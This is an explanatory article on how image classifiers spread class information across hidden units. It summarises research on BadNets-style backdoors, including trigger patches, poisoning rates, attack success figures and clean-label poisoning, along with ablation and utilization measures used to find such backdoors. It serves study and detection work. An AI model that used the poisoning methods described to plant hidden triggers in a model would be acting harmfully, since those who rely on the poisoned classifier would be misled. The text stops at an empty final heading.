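# How image classifiers spread class information across hidden units, and what a backdoor changes

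## Hidden units, class information and backdoors

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It computes the label using hundreds or thousands of small computing elements called hidden units, and information about what the image shows is spread across their outputs. A backdoored classifier also follows a rule its owner did not ask for. When a certain mark appears in an image, it returns a label that an attacker chose. It performs about as well on ordinary images as a classifier without a backdoor, so testing its accuracy does not reveal the extra rule. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. Researchers have since looked for traces of the extra rule inside such networks,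 and to do so they need to know how a network without a backdoor represents classes.

### From pixels to class scores

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

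where aᵢ is the list of outputs, or activations, of layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ hold the layer's weights and biases, and φ is the non-linear function. The image itself is a₀. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the network's labels match the correct ones on the training images as closely as possible.

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as input and produces one number per image. A convolutional layer uses filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image (or the previous layer's output) and produce one number at each position. The numbers from one filter form a map called a channel. Gu and colleagues count each position in the map as a separate neuron. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) treat the whole channel as one unit, which is more convenient for comparing networks because every position in a channel uses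 the same filter.

The network that Gu and colleagues used to classify handwritten digits takes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, and assigns it to one of ten digits. It has 16 channels in its first convolutional layer, 32 in its second, and 512 units in a fully connected layer. Counting each channel as one unit, that makes 560 hidden units. Networks for photographs have many more.

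The usual non-linear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zero is therefore a natural threshold, and a unit counts as on if its output is above zero and off if its output is zero. Many networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. When it comes just before the ReLU, it determines how much of the channel's range falls below zero.

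The final layer computes one score per class, each a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

### Where class information can sit

A unit carries class information if knowing its output reduces uncertainty about the image's class. With ten equally common classes, that uncertainty starts at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A unit that is on for every image of one class and off for all others removes about 0.47 bits. A unit that is on for five of the classes and off for the other five removes 1 bit, although it doesn't single out any class. Class selectivity, the gap between a unit's response to its preferred class and its average response to the others, is nevertheless higher for the first unit.

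Four units can together identify all ten classes if each class produces a different pattern of on and off units. A group of units can also carry information that no single unit in it carries. For example, two units might each be on for half the cat images and half the dog images, but always be both on or both off for cats and always differ for dogs. An image can then be identified as a cat or a dog from the two units together, but not from either one alone.

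Class information can also lie along a direction. Picture each image as a point in a space with one axis per unit, its position given by the activations. A direction in that space is a weighted sum of units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weight falls on one axis. The final layer works entirely with directions, one per class, so a class may be easy to read off there although no unit stands out as its detector. (The cat and dog pair shows a limit: no single direction separates those two classes, and the network would need a further hidden layer to do it.)

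Li and colleagues call a code local when single units carry it and distributed when many units share it. In the early layers of their networks, they found a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes. One proposed reason for sharing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several features (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*). Features that seldom occur together can share a unit with little interference. For example, one unit might respond to parts of both cats and cars.

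### How an attacker trains a backdoor in

Gu and colleagues built their best-known example from 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a small picture, about as large on the sign as a Post-it note would be, onto training images of stop signs, relabeled those images "speed limit", and trained a network on the altered and ordinary images together. The network learned the ordinary classes, along with the rule that a stop sign bearing the picture is a speed limit sign. In this scenario, the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector because the customer specifies the architecture, so the network has to recognize the trigger with the same set of units it uses to recognize the signs.

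The pasted picture is the trigger. The source class is the true class of the triggered images, here stop, and the target class is speed limit. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered or added. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, 10 per cent was enough. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. For the sign classifier, it was 90.3 per cent with a yellow square as the trigger, 94.2 per cent with a bomb and 93.7 per cent with a flower. The classifier also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign that had a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign, with 95 per cent confidence.

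Papers differ slightly in how they count attack success. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class, since those would get the target label anyway. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, an accurate clean model that ignores the trigger would score about 0 per cent under the first convention and about 10 per cent under the second.

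A backdoor also has to leave accuracy on ordinary images close to that of a clean model. The sign classifiers met this condition on average, with accuracies of 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the three triggers, against 90.0 for the clean model. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, was lower in the backdoored models, at 82.9, 76.3 and 84.7 per cent, against 88.3 in the clean model. This could be a side effect of the backdoor, but with only one model per trigger, it could also be random variation between training runs.

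A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a change computed for one image to make an unmodified network misclassify it. Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish the two in *Neural Cleanse* because the same backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images and the attacker must have tampered with the model. They define a backdoor as redirecting images from every other class to the target class, whereas the stop-sign attack redirects images from only one. Gu and colleagues also tried an attack with many target classes, in which a digit with the trigger is labeled as the next digit up.

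A backdoor trigger can be a patch covering a small part of the image, or a change to the whole image, such as a colour filter, a faint blended pattern or a slight geometric warp. The difference matters for hidden units because a patch alters a few positions in an early channel's map, while a colour filter can alter all of them, in both clean and backdoored networks. Abbasi and colleagues also list semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects such as a pair of glasses.

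Some attacks leave every label correct, so checking the training labels does not reveal them. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and the network learns to use it as evidence for that class. Abbasi and colleagues describe a version by Turner, Tsipras and Madry that also distorts the poisoned images with adversarial changes or generated content. This makes the real object harder to learn from, so the network relies more on the trigger. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes another early attack that needs no false labels.

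### Two models and two sets of images

Any measurement of a backdoored network's accuracy or hidden units should cover four cases: a clean and a backdoored model, each shown clean and triggered images. Gu and colleagues reported all four for a variant of the traffic-sign attack in which the yellow square leads to a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| | Clean images | Triggered images | Change |
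|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 90.0 | 82.0 | −8.0 |
| Backdoored model | 86.4 | 1.3 | −85.1 |

With the yellow square added, the backdoored model loses 85.1 points (bottom row) and the clean model loses 8. The clean model's loss is plausibly because the square covers part of the sign; on speed-limit signs, that model drops from 88.3 to 72.6 per cent. The trigger therefore causes an extra loss of 77.1 points in the backdoored model.

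The correction hardly matters in this case, but it matters more when the backdoor is weak. Gu and colleagues took their networks trained on American signs and retrained the last layers on Swedish signs. The yellow square then lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5, so nearly a fifth of the apparent backdoor effect came from the square itself.

Comparing the two models on clean images tests whether the backdoor has changed how the network handles ordinary classes. It is also the only comparison available to a buyer who has never seen the trigger. However, any two trained networks differ, so a gap between one clean and one backdoored model means little until replicates, models retrained on the same data from other random seeds, show how large ordinary gaps are. Comparing the two models on triggered images keeps the input the same for both, but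 also requires replicates. Comparing a clean model on clean images with a backdoored model on triggered ones changes both the model and the input, so the result cannot be attributed to either alone.

Experimenters most often leave out testing the clean model on triggered images, though some triggers have a large effect on it. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports using one clean network to design a trigger that pushes images towards the target class, then testing the trigger on a second clean network. The second network predicted the target label 74.82 per cent of the time, compared with 0.52 per cent for an ordinary BadNets patch. An experimenter who used the designed trigger and looked only at a backdoored network would find large changes inside it and could attribute them to the backdoor, even though the trigger's pixels alone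 produce much of the effect.

Ordinary objects can also act as triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It argues that without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a rare but genuine feature. If so, the trigger's pixels alone cannot separate the two cases, and a clean model is needed for comparison. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) makes this comparison. Triggers built for poisoned classifiers reached 100 per cent success on all eight backdoored models from TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors. Two clean TrojAI models still labelled more than half of the patched images correctly, though the triggers may well have caused some errors there too.

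Claims about hidden units have the same gap. In the last convolutional layer of the backdoored sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, which they described as dedicated to detecting the backdoor. Their plot shows only the backdoored network. A clean network might also have units that respond to a yellow square, without that response causing a wrong label.

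### Why units in two networks do not pair up

The missing cell is easy to fill for accuracy, which means the same thing in every model. It is harder to fill for a single unit, because channel 57 in one network has no particular relation to channel 57 in another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) explain why in *Git Re-Basin*. A matrix P can reorder the units of a layer. The layer's weights W become PW, its biases b become Pb, and the next layer's weights are multiplied on the right by Pᵀ, which undoes the reordering. The new network gives exactly the same output for every image. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ such orderings, and only the random seed determines which one training reaches.

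Hidden units in separately trained networks differ in more than their order, so reordering alone cannot fully match them. Ainsworth and colleagues describe a procedure that runs the same images through both networks and picks the reordering with the best overall agreement between activations. Li and colleagues had earlier measured how closely individual units match. They trained four networks of one design from different seeds, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. For each unit in one network, they then found the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another. The share of units whose best match had a correlation below 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first convolutional layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth.

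Some of these units have no single partner in the other network because several units there together represent the same information. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer unit well from about five units of the other network, on average. Two networks may represent the same set of features, such as those of human faces, with six filters in one and five in the other, so a one-to-one pairing must leave one filter unmatched.

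Superposition, in which one unit mixes several features, would also make units harder to match across networks. Longon and colleagues calculate that the correlation between a unit representing one feature and a unit mixing that feature equally with two others is only 1/√3, about 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature. They confirmed that small artificial networks trained from different seeds mix the same features differently. The evidence for full-sized networks is indirect. Longon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate mixed features, on pairs of ResNet50 models and pairs of vision transformers. This improved the match between models in the deep layers of both designs but worsened it in ResNet50's intermediate layer. They acknowledge that the autoencoders may be constructing new features instead of recovering existing ones.

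Separately trained networks still have some similar units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), reviewing the vision literature, reports that unit-level matching scores are well above chance and that early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points to "Rosetta neurons", units that recur across architectures and tasks. But a clean and a backdoored model trained from scratch will contain many unmatched units for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so an unmatched unit is poor evidence of a backdoor.

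Experimenters can avoid this problem by following one unit within one model, from clean to triggered images, so that no matching is necessary. Between models, they can compare quantities that do not depend on the order of the units. Examples are the largest change that the trigger causes in any unit of a layer, and utilization, which measures how many of a layer's on/off patterns the images of one class use and how evenly. Units can also be compared directly when two models share the same layers. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers unchanged when they retrained their network on Swedish signs, so they could check that the neurons that had responded to the yellow square on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones.

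## Removing class-selective units from clean classifiers

Ablation tests a unit within a single model by silencing it, running the test images again and measuring how much worse the network performs. From 2018, researchers used ablation on clean classifiers to test the intuitive idea that a classifier depends most on the units that respond most selectively to one class. Their results seemed to conflict, largely because they had measured different kinds of performance loss.

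### Selectivity and mutual information

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all test images of each class. For a channel, they first averaged over all positions in its map. The index is

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is the highest class mean and μᵣₑₛₜ is the mean over all the other classes. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average in every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for one class only.

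Mutual information expresses the class information in a unit's output T as a number of bits. With Y for the class, it is

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the output, meaning its uncertainty in bits, and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, estimated these quantities for ReLU networks by recording only whether each unit's output was above zero. Recording the outputs on finer scales gave similar results.

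As in the earlier ten-class example, the two measures can rank units in opposite orders. With four equally likely classes, A to D, a unit that outputs 5 for class A and 0 otherwise has a selectivity of (5 − 0)/(5 + 0) = 1. It is on for a quarter of the images, so its entropy is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or 0.81 bits. The class fully determines the output, so H(T | Y) is zero and the mutual information is also 0.81 bits. A second unit outputs 5 for both A and B and 0 otherwise. Its highest class mean is 5 and the other three classes average 5/3, so its selectivity is only 0.5. But it is on for half the images, so its mutual information is higher, at 1 bit.

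| Output of the unit | Selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for A; 0 for B, C and D | 1 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 for A and B; 0 for C and D | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 105 for A; 100 for B, C and D | 0.02 | 0.81 bits |
| 5 for one in a hundred images of A; otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.005 bits |

The bottom two rows show how the index can mislead. Adding 100 to every output of the first unit reduces its selectivity almost to zero, although the exact outputs still identify class A perfectly. An on/off code with its threshold at zero would miss this, because the unit is always on. The last unit has perfect selectivity but almost never responds. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a similar problem in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Of the several selectivity measures it compares, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, which appears from its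 name to be an index of this kind, gave misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

Neither measure detects information that two units carry only jointly, as in the earlier cat and dog pair. Amjad and colleagues describe such a case as an exclusive or (XOR), where the class is 0 if two on/off units agree and 1 if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the class. Its selectivity is also 0, because its average output is 0.5 in both classes. Together the two units carry 1 bit, and silencing either one would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

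### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues silenced units in three clean networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes); and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They silenced a unit by fixing its output at zero, treating a whole channel as one unit. Fixing the output at the unit's average activation instead did more damage.

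In single ablation, they silenced one unit at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss, the error measure that training minimizes, computed on test images. They then compared this effect with the unit's selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In the MNIST network, the correlation was 0.095, and silencing many of the highly selective units barely affected the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to be less important. Removing selective channels from the ImageNet network did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of importance, though it was somewhat related to importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

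The negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. In later layers, the two were unrelated. Removing early units did more damage than removing later ones in all three networks, and selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional networks. Pooling all the layers can therefore make selective units look unimportant only because more of them are in late layers.

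The same researchers also used cumulative ablation, silencing more and more units in random order and measuring how accuracy fell. Networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without random labels, the five that performed best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that performed worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. Because the units were silenced in random order, these experiments test how much a network depends on its units in general, not on selective units in particular.

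Batch normalization made networks more robust to cumulative ablation. It also lowered the selectivity of channels and raised their mutual information with the class, as in the change from the first row of the table to the second. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying networks through such units could mislead researchers. They did not measure selectivity for smaller features, such as textures or object parts, and left open whether their result applied to those features.

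### Damage to single classes

Removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a small residual network, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and on Places, which has 365 scene classes.

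One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Places has 365 classes with equally many test images, so a drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of more than 10 per cent in some class when removed, but removing any single unit in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

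The largest drop among 365 classes will be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by rotating the space of activations at random, silencing one of the rotated directions, and rotating back. The rotation alone leaves the network's output unchanged, so any loss comes from the direction removed. Removing individual units caused larger worst-class drops than removing random directions, even though both measurements involved the same search for the worst class.

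They also removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class had fallen by about 28 per cent on average after five units, and by more than 40 per cent after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. A class can therefore depend heavily on a small group of units, though this method chooses units by how much their removal reduces accuracy, regardless of their selectivity.

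Zhou and colleagues disagree with the earlier work less than it first appears. They confirmed that selectivity does not identify the units that matter most for overall accuracy; the more selective ones mattered slightly less. But they also found that removing more selective units caused larger accuracy drops in the worst-hit class, and described this relationship as strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, put the correlation at about −0.22 (negative because a drop counts as a negative change) in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* and called it significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

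Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starts. They fitted a simple classifier on three copies to predict, from a unit's selectivity, which class would suffer most from the unit's removal, then tested it on the other two. It was right for 38.08 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for guessing evenly among the 365 classes. Selectivity therefore reveals a good deal about a unit's role, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

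Training methods also affect how much units specialize. Batch normalization and dropout, which silences random units during training, both reduced the worst-class drops. Applying dropout to channels of the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the drops there, but it increased them one layer earlier and made the network 2 per cent less accurate.

Average accuracy alone is a poor safety check when pruning units to disable a backdoor, because the pruning can greatly reduce accuracy on one class without changing the average much.

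### Redundancy and cumulative ablation

Silencing one unit can leave the predicted label unchanged even when the network uses the information that unit carries. Suppose two identical units each add 5 to the score of class A, and the strongest rival class scores 3. A wins 10 to 3 with both units working and 5 to 3 with either one silenced, but loses if both are silenced. Silencing them one at a time would make each look unimportant, although the label depends on the pair.

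Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation for this reason. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 50 networks per setting on the first two datasets and 35 on CIFAR-10. They ranked units once by mutual information and once by a score that is high when a unit's output for one class differs sharply from its usual output. In the four-class example above, the second score is 2 bits for the unit that detects A and 1 bit for the unit that detects A or B. They then removed units from either end of each ranking.

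When all the MNIST network's units were ranked together, removing the least informative ones hurt the network more than removing random ones, much as the earlier results would suggest. But individual first-layer units generally carried less class information than second-layer units, so this procedure removed mostly first-layer units. The second layer then lacked the general features it used to build class-specific ones. The effect was severe with dropout, because most first-layer units ranked below every second-layer unit.

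Ranking units within each layer reversed the result. In ReLU networks, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did more harm than removing random units, and removing the least informative ones did less. Amjad and colleagues called this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

This explanation does not settle the whole dispute. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed layers separately, and in their CIFAR-10 network the negative relation persisted in the early layers. That network was convolutional and used batch normalization. The networks of Amjad and colleagues had no convolutional layers, and they gave less clear results when trained with batch normalization or when built with sigmoid units, which use a smooth curve instead of the ReLU. Even with ReLU units, removing units with low selectivity scores from the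 second layer of the FashionMNIST network hurt performance more than removing random ones.

In the CIFAR-10 networks, redundancy differed considerably between layers. About 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 destroyed classification, while keeping only those 70 had a negligible effect. In the fourth hidden layer, with 500 units, classification failed only after removing about 250 of the most informative units, yet 100 of them were enough for full accuracy. Most units in that layer would show little effect if removed one at a time.

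### Training against selectivity

Ablation starts from a finished network, which learned its task with every unit in place. To find out whether a network needs to develop selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training itself. They minimized

loss = cross-entropy − α · μ_SI

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss and μ_SI is the average selectivity index, taken first over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained 20 replicates for each setting.

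The main test used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the penalty, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy did not differ significantly from the unpenalized network's. Stronger penalties, which pushed selectivity below about 0.10, increasingly reduced accuracy.

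The other networks did not gain accuracy, but most of their selectivity could also be removed with little loss. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 per cent. In a network similar to VGG16, an older convolutional design, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.5 per cent.

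Rewarding selectivity had a much worse effect. ResNet18's accuracy fell even at the smallest reward tested and dropped to about 25 per cent at α = 5. Most units were still active for at least 80 per cent of inputs at a strength where accuracy had already suffered, which suggests that the loss was not caused by units responding to hardly any images.

Training with the penalty could move selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, rescalings and constant shifts of the activations. In ResNet18, penalized networks differed more from unpenalized networks than from one another at every strength except the weakest, −0.1. The penalty therefore did more than shift activations by a constant, as in the table's third row. Second,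 they searched each layer for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, which is the more direct evidence that the penalty did not just relocate selectivity.

In the final two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Directions that single out a class remained close to the output, where the final layer has to compute one score per class. The experiments show that a network can classify well with little selectivity in its individual units, but not that it can do without class information, since a unit can lose selectivity and gain mutual information at the same time.

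### Selective units in the first epochs

If networks can do without most of their selectivity, why does ordinary training produce it? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for a reason by tracking selectivity in ResNet50 as it trained on ImageNet. The network has four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7, each with several layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch, or first pass through the training images. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in modules 4 to 6 but stayed high in module 7.

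They silenced channels at different stages of training, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In modules 4 and 6, silencing selective channels hurt more in the early epochs than later. Module 5 showed this pattern less clearly. But in all three modules, silencing random channels did more damage than silencing selective ones at every stage. In module 7, silencing selective channels did more damage throughout.

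Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to modules 4 to 6, with α = −20. Using it from the start lowered training and validation accuracy. Waiting one epoch avoided most of this drop, and a network penalized only from epoch 5 performed almost as well as one without the penalty. A network penalized only for its first four epochs recovered by about epoch 20.

To explain this, they propose that all layers first learn crude class detectors together, with later layers relying on those in earlier ones. In support, they found that activations in early and late modules were much more similar during the first few epochs than afterwards, which suggests that the network was still close to a linear function. This fits the timing, but they did not test the mechanism directly and describe it as speculation.

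Another possible explanation for the results of the penalty experiment is that a network in its first epoch is vulnerable to any strong disturbance, whether or not it involves selectivity. Rewarding selectivity early also hurt performance, and both interventions made the network predict some classes too often at first. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, modules 4 and 5 showed no early rise in selectivity, yet a penalty from the start still did more harm than one from epoch 5. An equally strong early penalty on an unrelated property of the activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

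### Three different questions

Removing one unit from a trained network tests whether the network needs that unit when all the others remain. Removing many units tests whether the network depends on them as a group, and the result varies with which units are chosen and, as the layers of the CIFAR-10 networks showed, with how many redundant copies of them the layer contains. Training against selectivity tests whether a different network, which could develop another organization during training, can reach the same accuracy.

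A class-selective unit can be important in one trained network without being necessary in every good classifier. Removing AlexNet's bed unit shows that it helps that particular network recognize bedrooms. A network trained with a penalty on class selectivity might recognize bedrooms equally well using many less selective units, but this would not mean that the bed unit has no effect in AlexNet.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes these limits of single-unit ablation and proposes a more demanding test. If selective units are necessary, removing a unit that responds to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should grow with the unit's selectivity. The test also involves removing a direction that represents curves across many units. If this lowers accuracy more than removing single units does, the network relies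 more on the distributed code. The rotation control of Zhou and colleagues is similar to this second step, but it used random directions, which may not have represented any particular feature.

### Later work on specialized units

Recent experiments on other kinds of model agree with the class-by-class findings. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an audio model in which 26 units were specific to both classical music and jazz. Silencing them affected classification of individual genres more than silencing random units did. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines three models that answer questions about images, using questions about 25 cultural groups. Removing units associated with one culture mainly reduced performance on questions about that culture, while removing random units changed little. Both experiments disabled units after training,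 so they do not show whether the models needed to learn such units.

Zhou and colleagues had found that the total absolute size of a unit's weights was related to both the overall loss and the worst-class loss from removing the unit. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether size also identifies important individual weights, each a single connection between units. On CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, another reduced version of ImageNet, the largest tenth of the weights overlapped with the most important tenth by about 25 per cent at most. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 per cent, so large weights are more likely to be important, but size is a weak guide.

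They also retrained networks after removing weights, to test whether the remaining connections could take over the lost function. When they removed the largest tenth of the weights, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 per cent below its original level despite retraining. Most of this loss came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent of weights. When they removed other groups from the largest tenth, the networks recovered almost fully.

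## Counting activation patterns for each class in small networks

Class selectivity scores each unit separately, so it can miss information that a layer encodes through combinations of units. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured whole layers instead. They recorded which units were on for each image, collected the combinations that the images of each class produced, and compared them with all the combinations the layer could produce. They expected a backdoor to change the result, because a network that has learned an extra rule might need more combinations.

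### From outputs to activation patterns

The first step is to replace each output of a layer with 1 if it is above zero and with 0 otherwise. If three units output 2.3, 0 and 0.4, the layer's activation pattern is 101. A layer of N units has 2ᴺ possible patterns, so two units have 4, eight have 256 and 64 have about 18 billion billion.

A fully connected layer produces one pattern per image, while a convolutional layer produces one at every position of its map, with one digit per channel. TensorState's *A Simple Tensorflow Tutorial*, a guide to a software library for recording these patterns, uses the example of a 5 × 5 filter sliding over a 28 × 28 pixel image. The filter fits in 24 × 24 positions, so 10,000 images yield 5,760,000 patterns, counting repeats.

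The zero threshold suits ReLU units but not every other kind. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so a zero threshold would count every sigmoid unit as always on. Yet Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2022), in *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, justify the threshold partly by saying that most activation functions, including the sigmoid, are centred around zero. The code also doesn't record how strongly a unit responds, since outputs of 0.01 and 50 both become 1.

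The idea of counting patterns came from research on network size. In *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks*, Schaub and Hotaling (2020) wanted to know whether a layer had more units than it needed. They pooled the patterns from all images, calculated their entropy and divided it by the number of units. The NIST researchers applied similar measures to each class separately.

### Three measures of utilization

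Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues define the utilization of a layer by one class in three ways. Let n be the number of possible patterns, and let qᵢ be the fraction of the class's recorded patterns that are pattern i. The measures are

share of patterns used = (number of different patterns that occur) / n

normalized entropy = (−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ) / log₂ n

divergence = Σ qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ / pᵢ), with pᵢ = 1/n

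The first measure ignores how often each pattern occurs. The second is 0 if every image produces the same pattern and 1 if all possible patterns are equally common. The third is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the observed frequencies are from a uniform distribution, where every possible pattern is equally likely.

Unlike the other two, the divergence falls as utilization rises. Substituting 1/n for pᵢ shows why:

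divergence = log₂ n − H = log₂ n × (1 − normalized entropy)

where H is the entropy of the patterns. More varied patterns have a higher entropy, which leaves a smaller gap to the maximum of log₂ n. Within one layer, the second and third measures therefore carry the same information in opposite directions. Between layers of different widths they can disagree. At a normalized entropy of 50 per cent, an 8-unit layer has a divergence of 4 bits and a 64-unit layer has one of 32.

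The published definition of qᵢ contains an apparent slip. It divides the count of each pattern by n, the number of possible patterns, but the fractions in an entropy formula have to add up to 1. The correct divisor is the total number of patterns observed, including repeats. Suppose 100 images pass through a two-unit layer, and 50 produce 00 and 50 produce 01. Dividing by the four possible patterns gives 12.5 for each and an impossible entropy of −91 bits. Dividing by the 100 observed patterns gives 0.5 for each and an entropy of 1 bit. (Division by n is right for the first measure, as long as each pattern counts only once.)

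The error probably affects the text and not the results, because Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues collected their pattern statistics with TensorState, which calculates entropy from the number of times each pattern occurs.

### Equal utilization without a shared pattern

A layer of two units has four possible activation patterns. If images of class A produce 00 and 01 equally often, and images of class B produce 10 and 11 equally often, each class has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 2. Its normalized entropy is therefore 50 per cent, and its divergence is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

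| Class | Patterns | Share used | Normalized entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 and 01, half each | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| B | 10 and 11, half each | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| C | 00 for 99% of images; the other three equally often for the rest | 100% | 5% | 1.9 bits |

Class C has the highest share of patterns used, although nearly all its images produce the same one. A few unusual images are enough to raise the first measure to its maximum, but they barely change the other two.

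Classes A and B have identical utilization on all three measures, yet they have no pattern in common. The first unit is off for every image of A and on for every image of B, so it identifies the class perfectly. If images of both classes produced 00 and 01 equally often, all three measures would stay the same for A and B, but nobody could tell the classes apart from this layer's patterns. Utilization therefore measures how varied a class's patterns are, not which class they encode. Mutual information is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second, so it does distinguish them.

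A backdoor could thus replace every pattern of a class with a different one and leave its utilization unchanged.

### Backdoors in dot patterns

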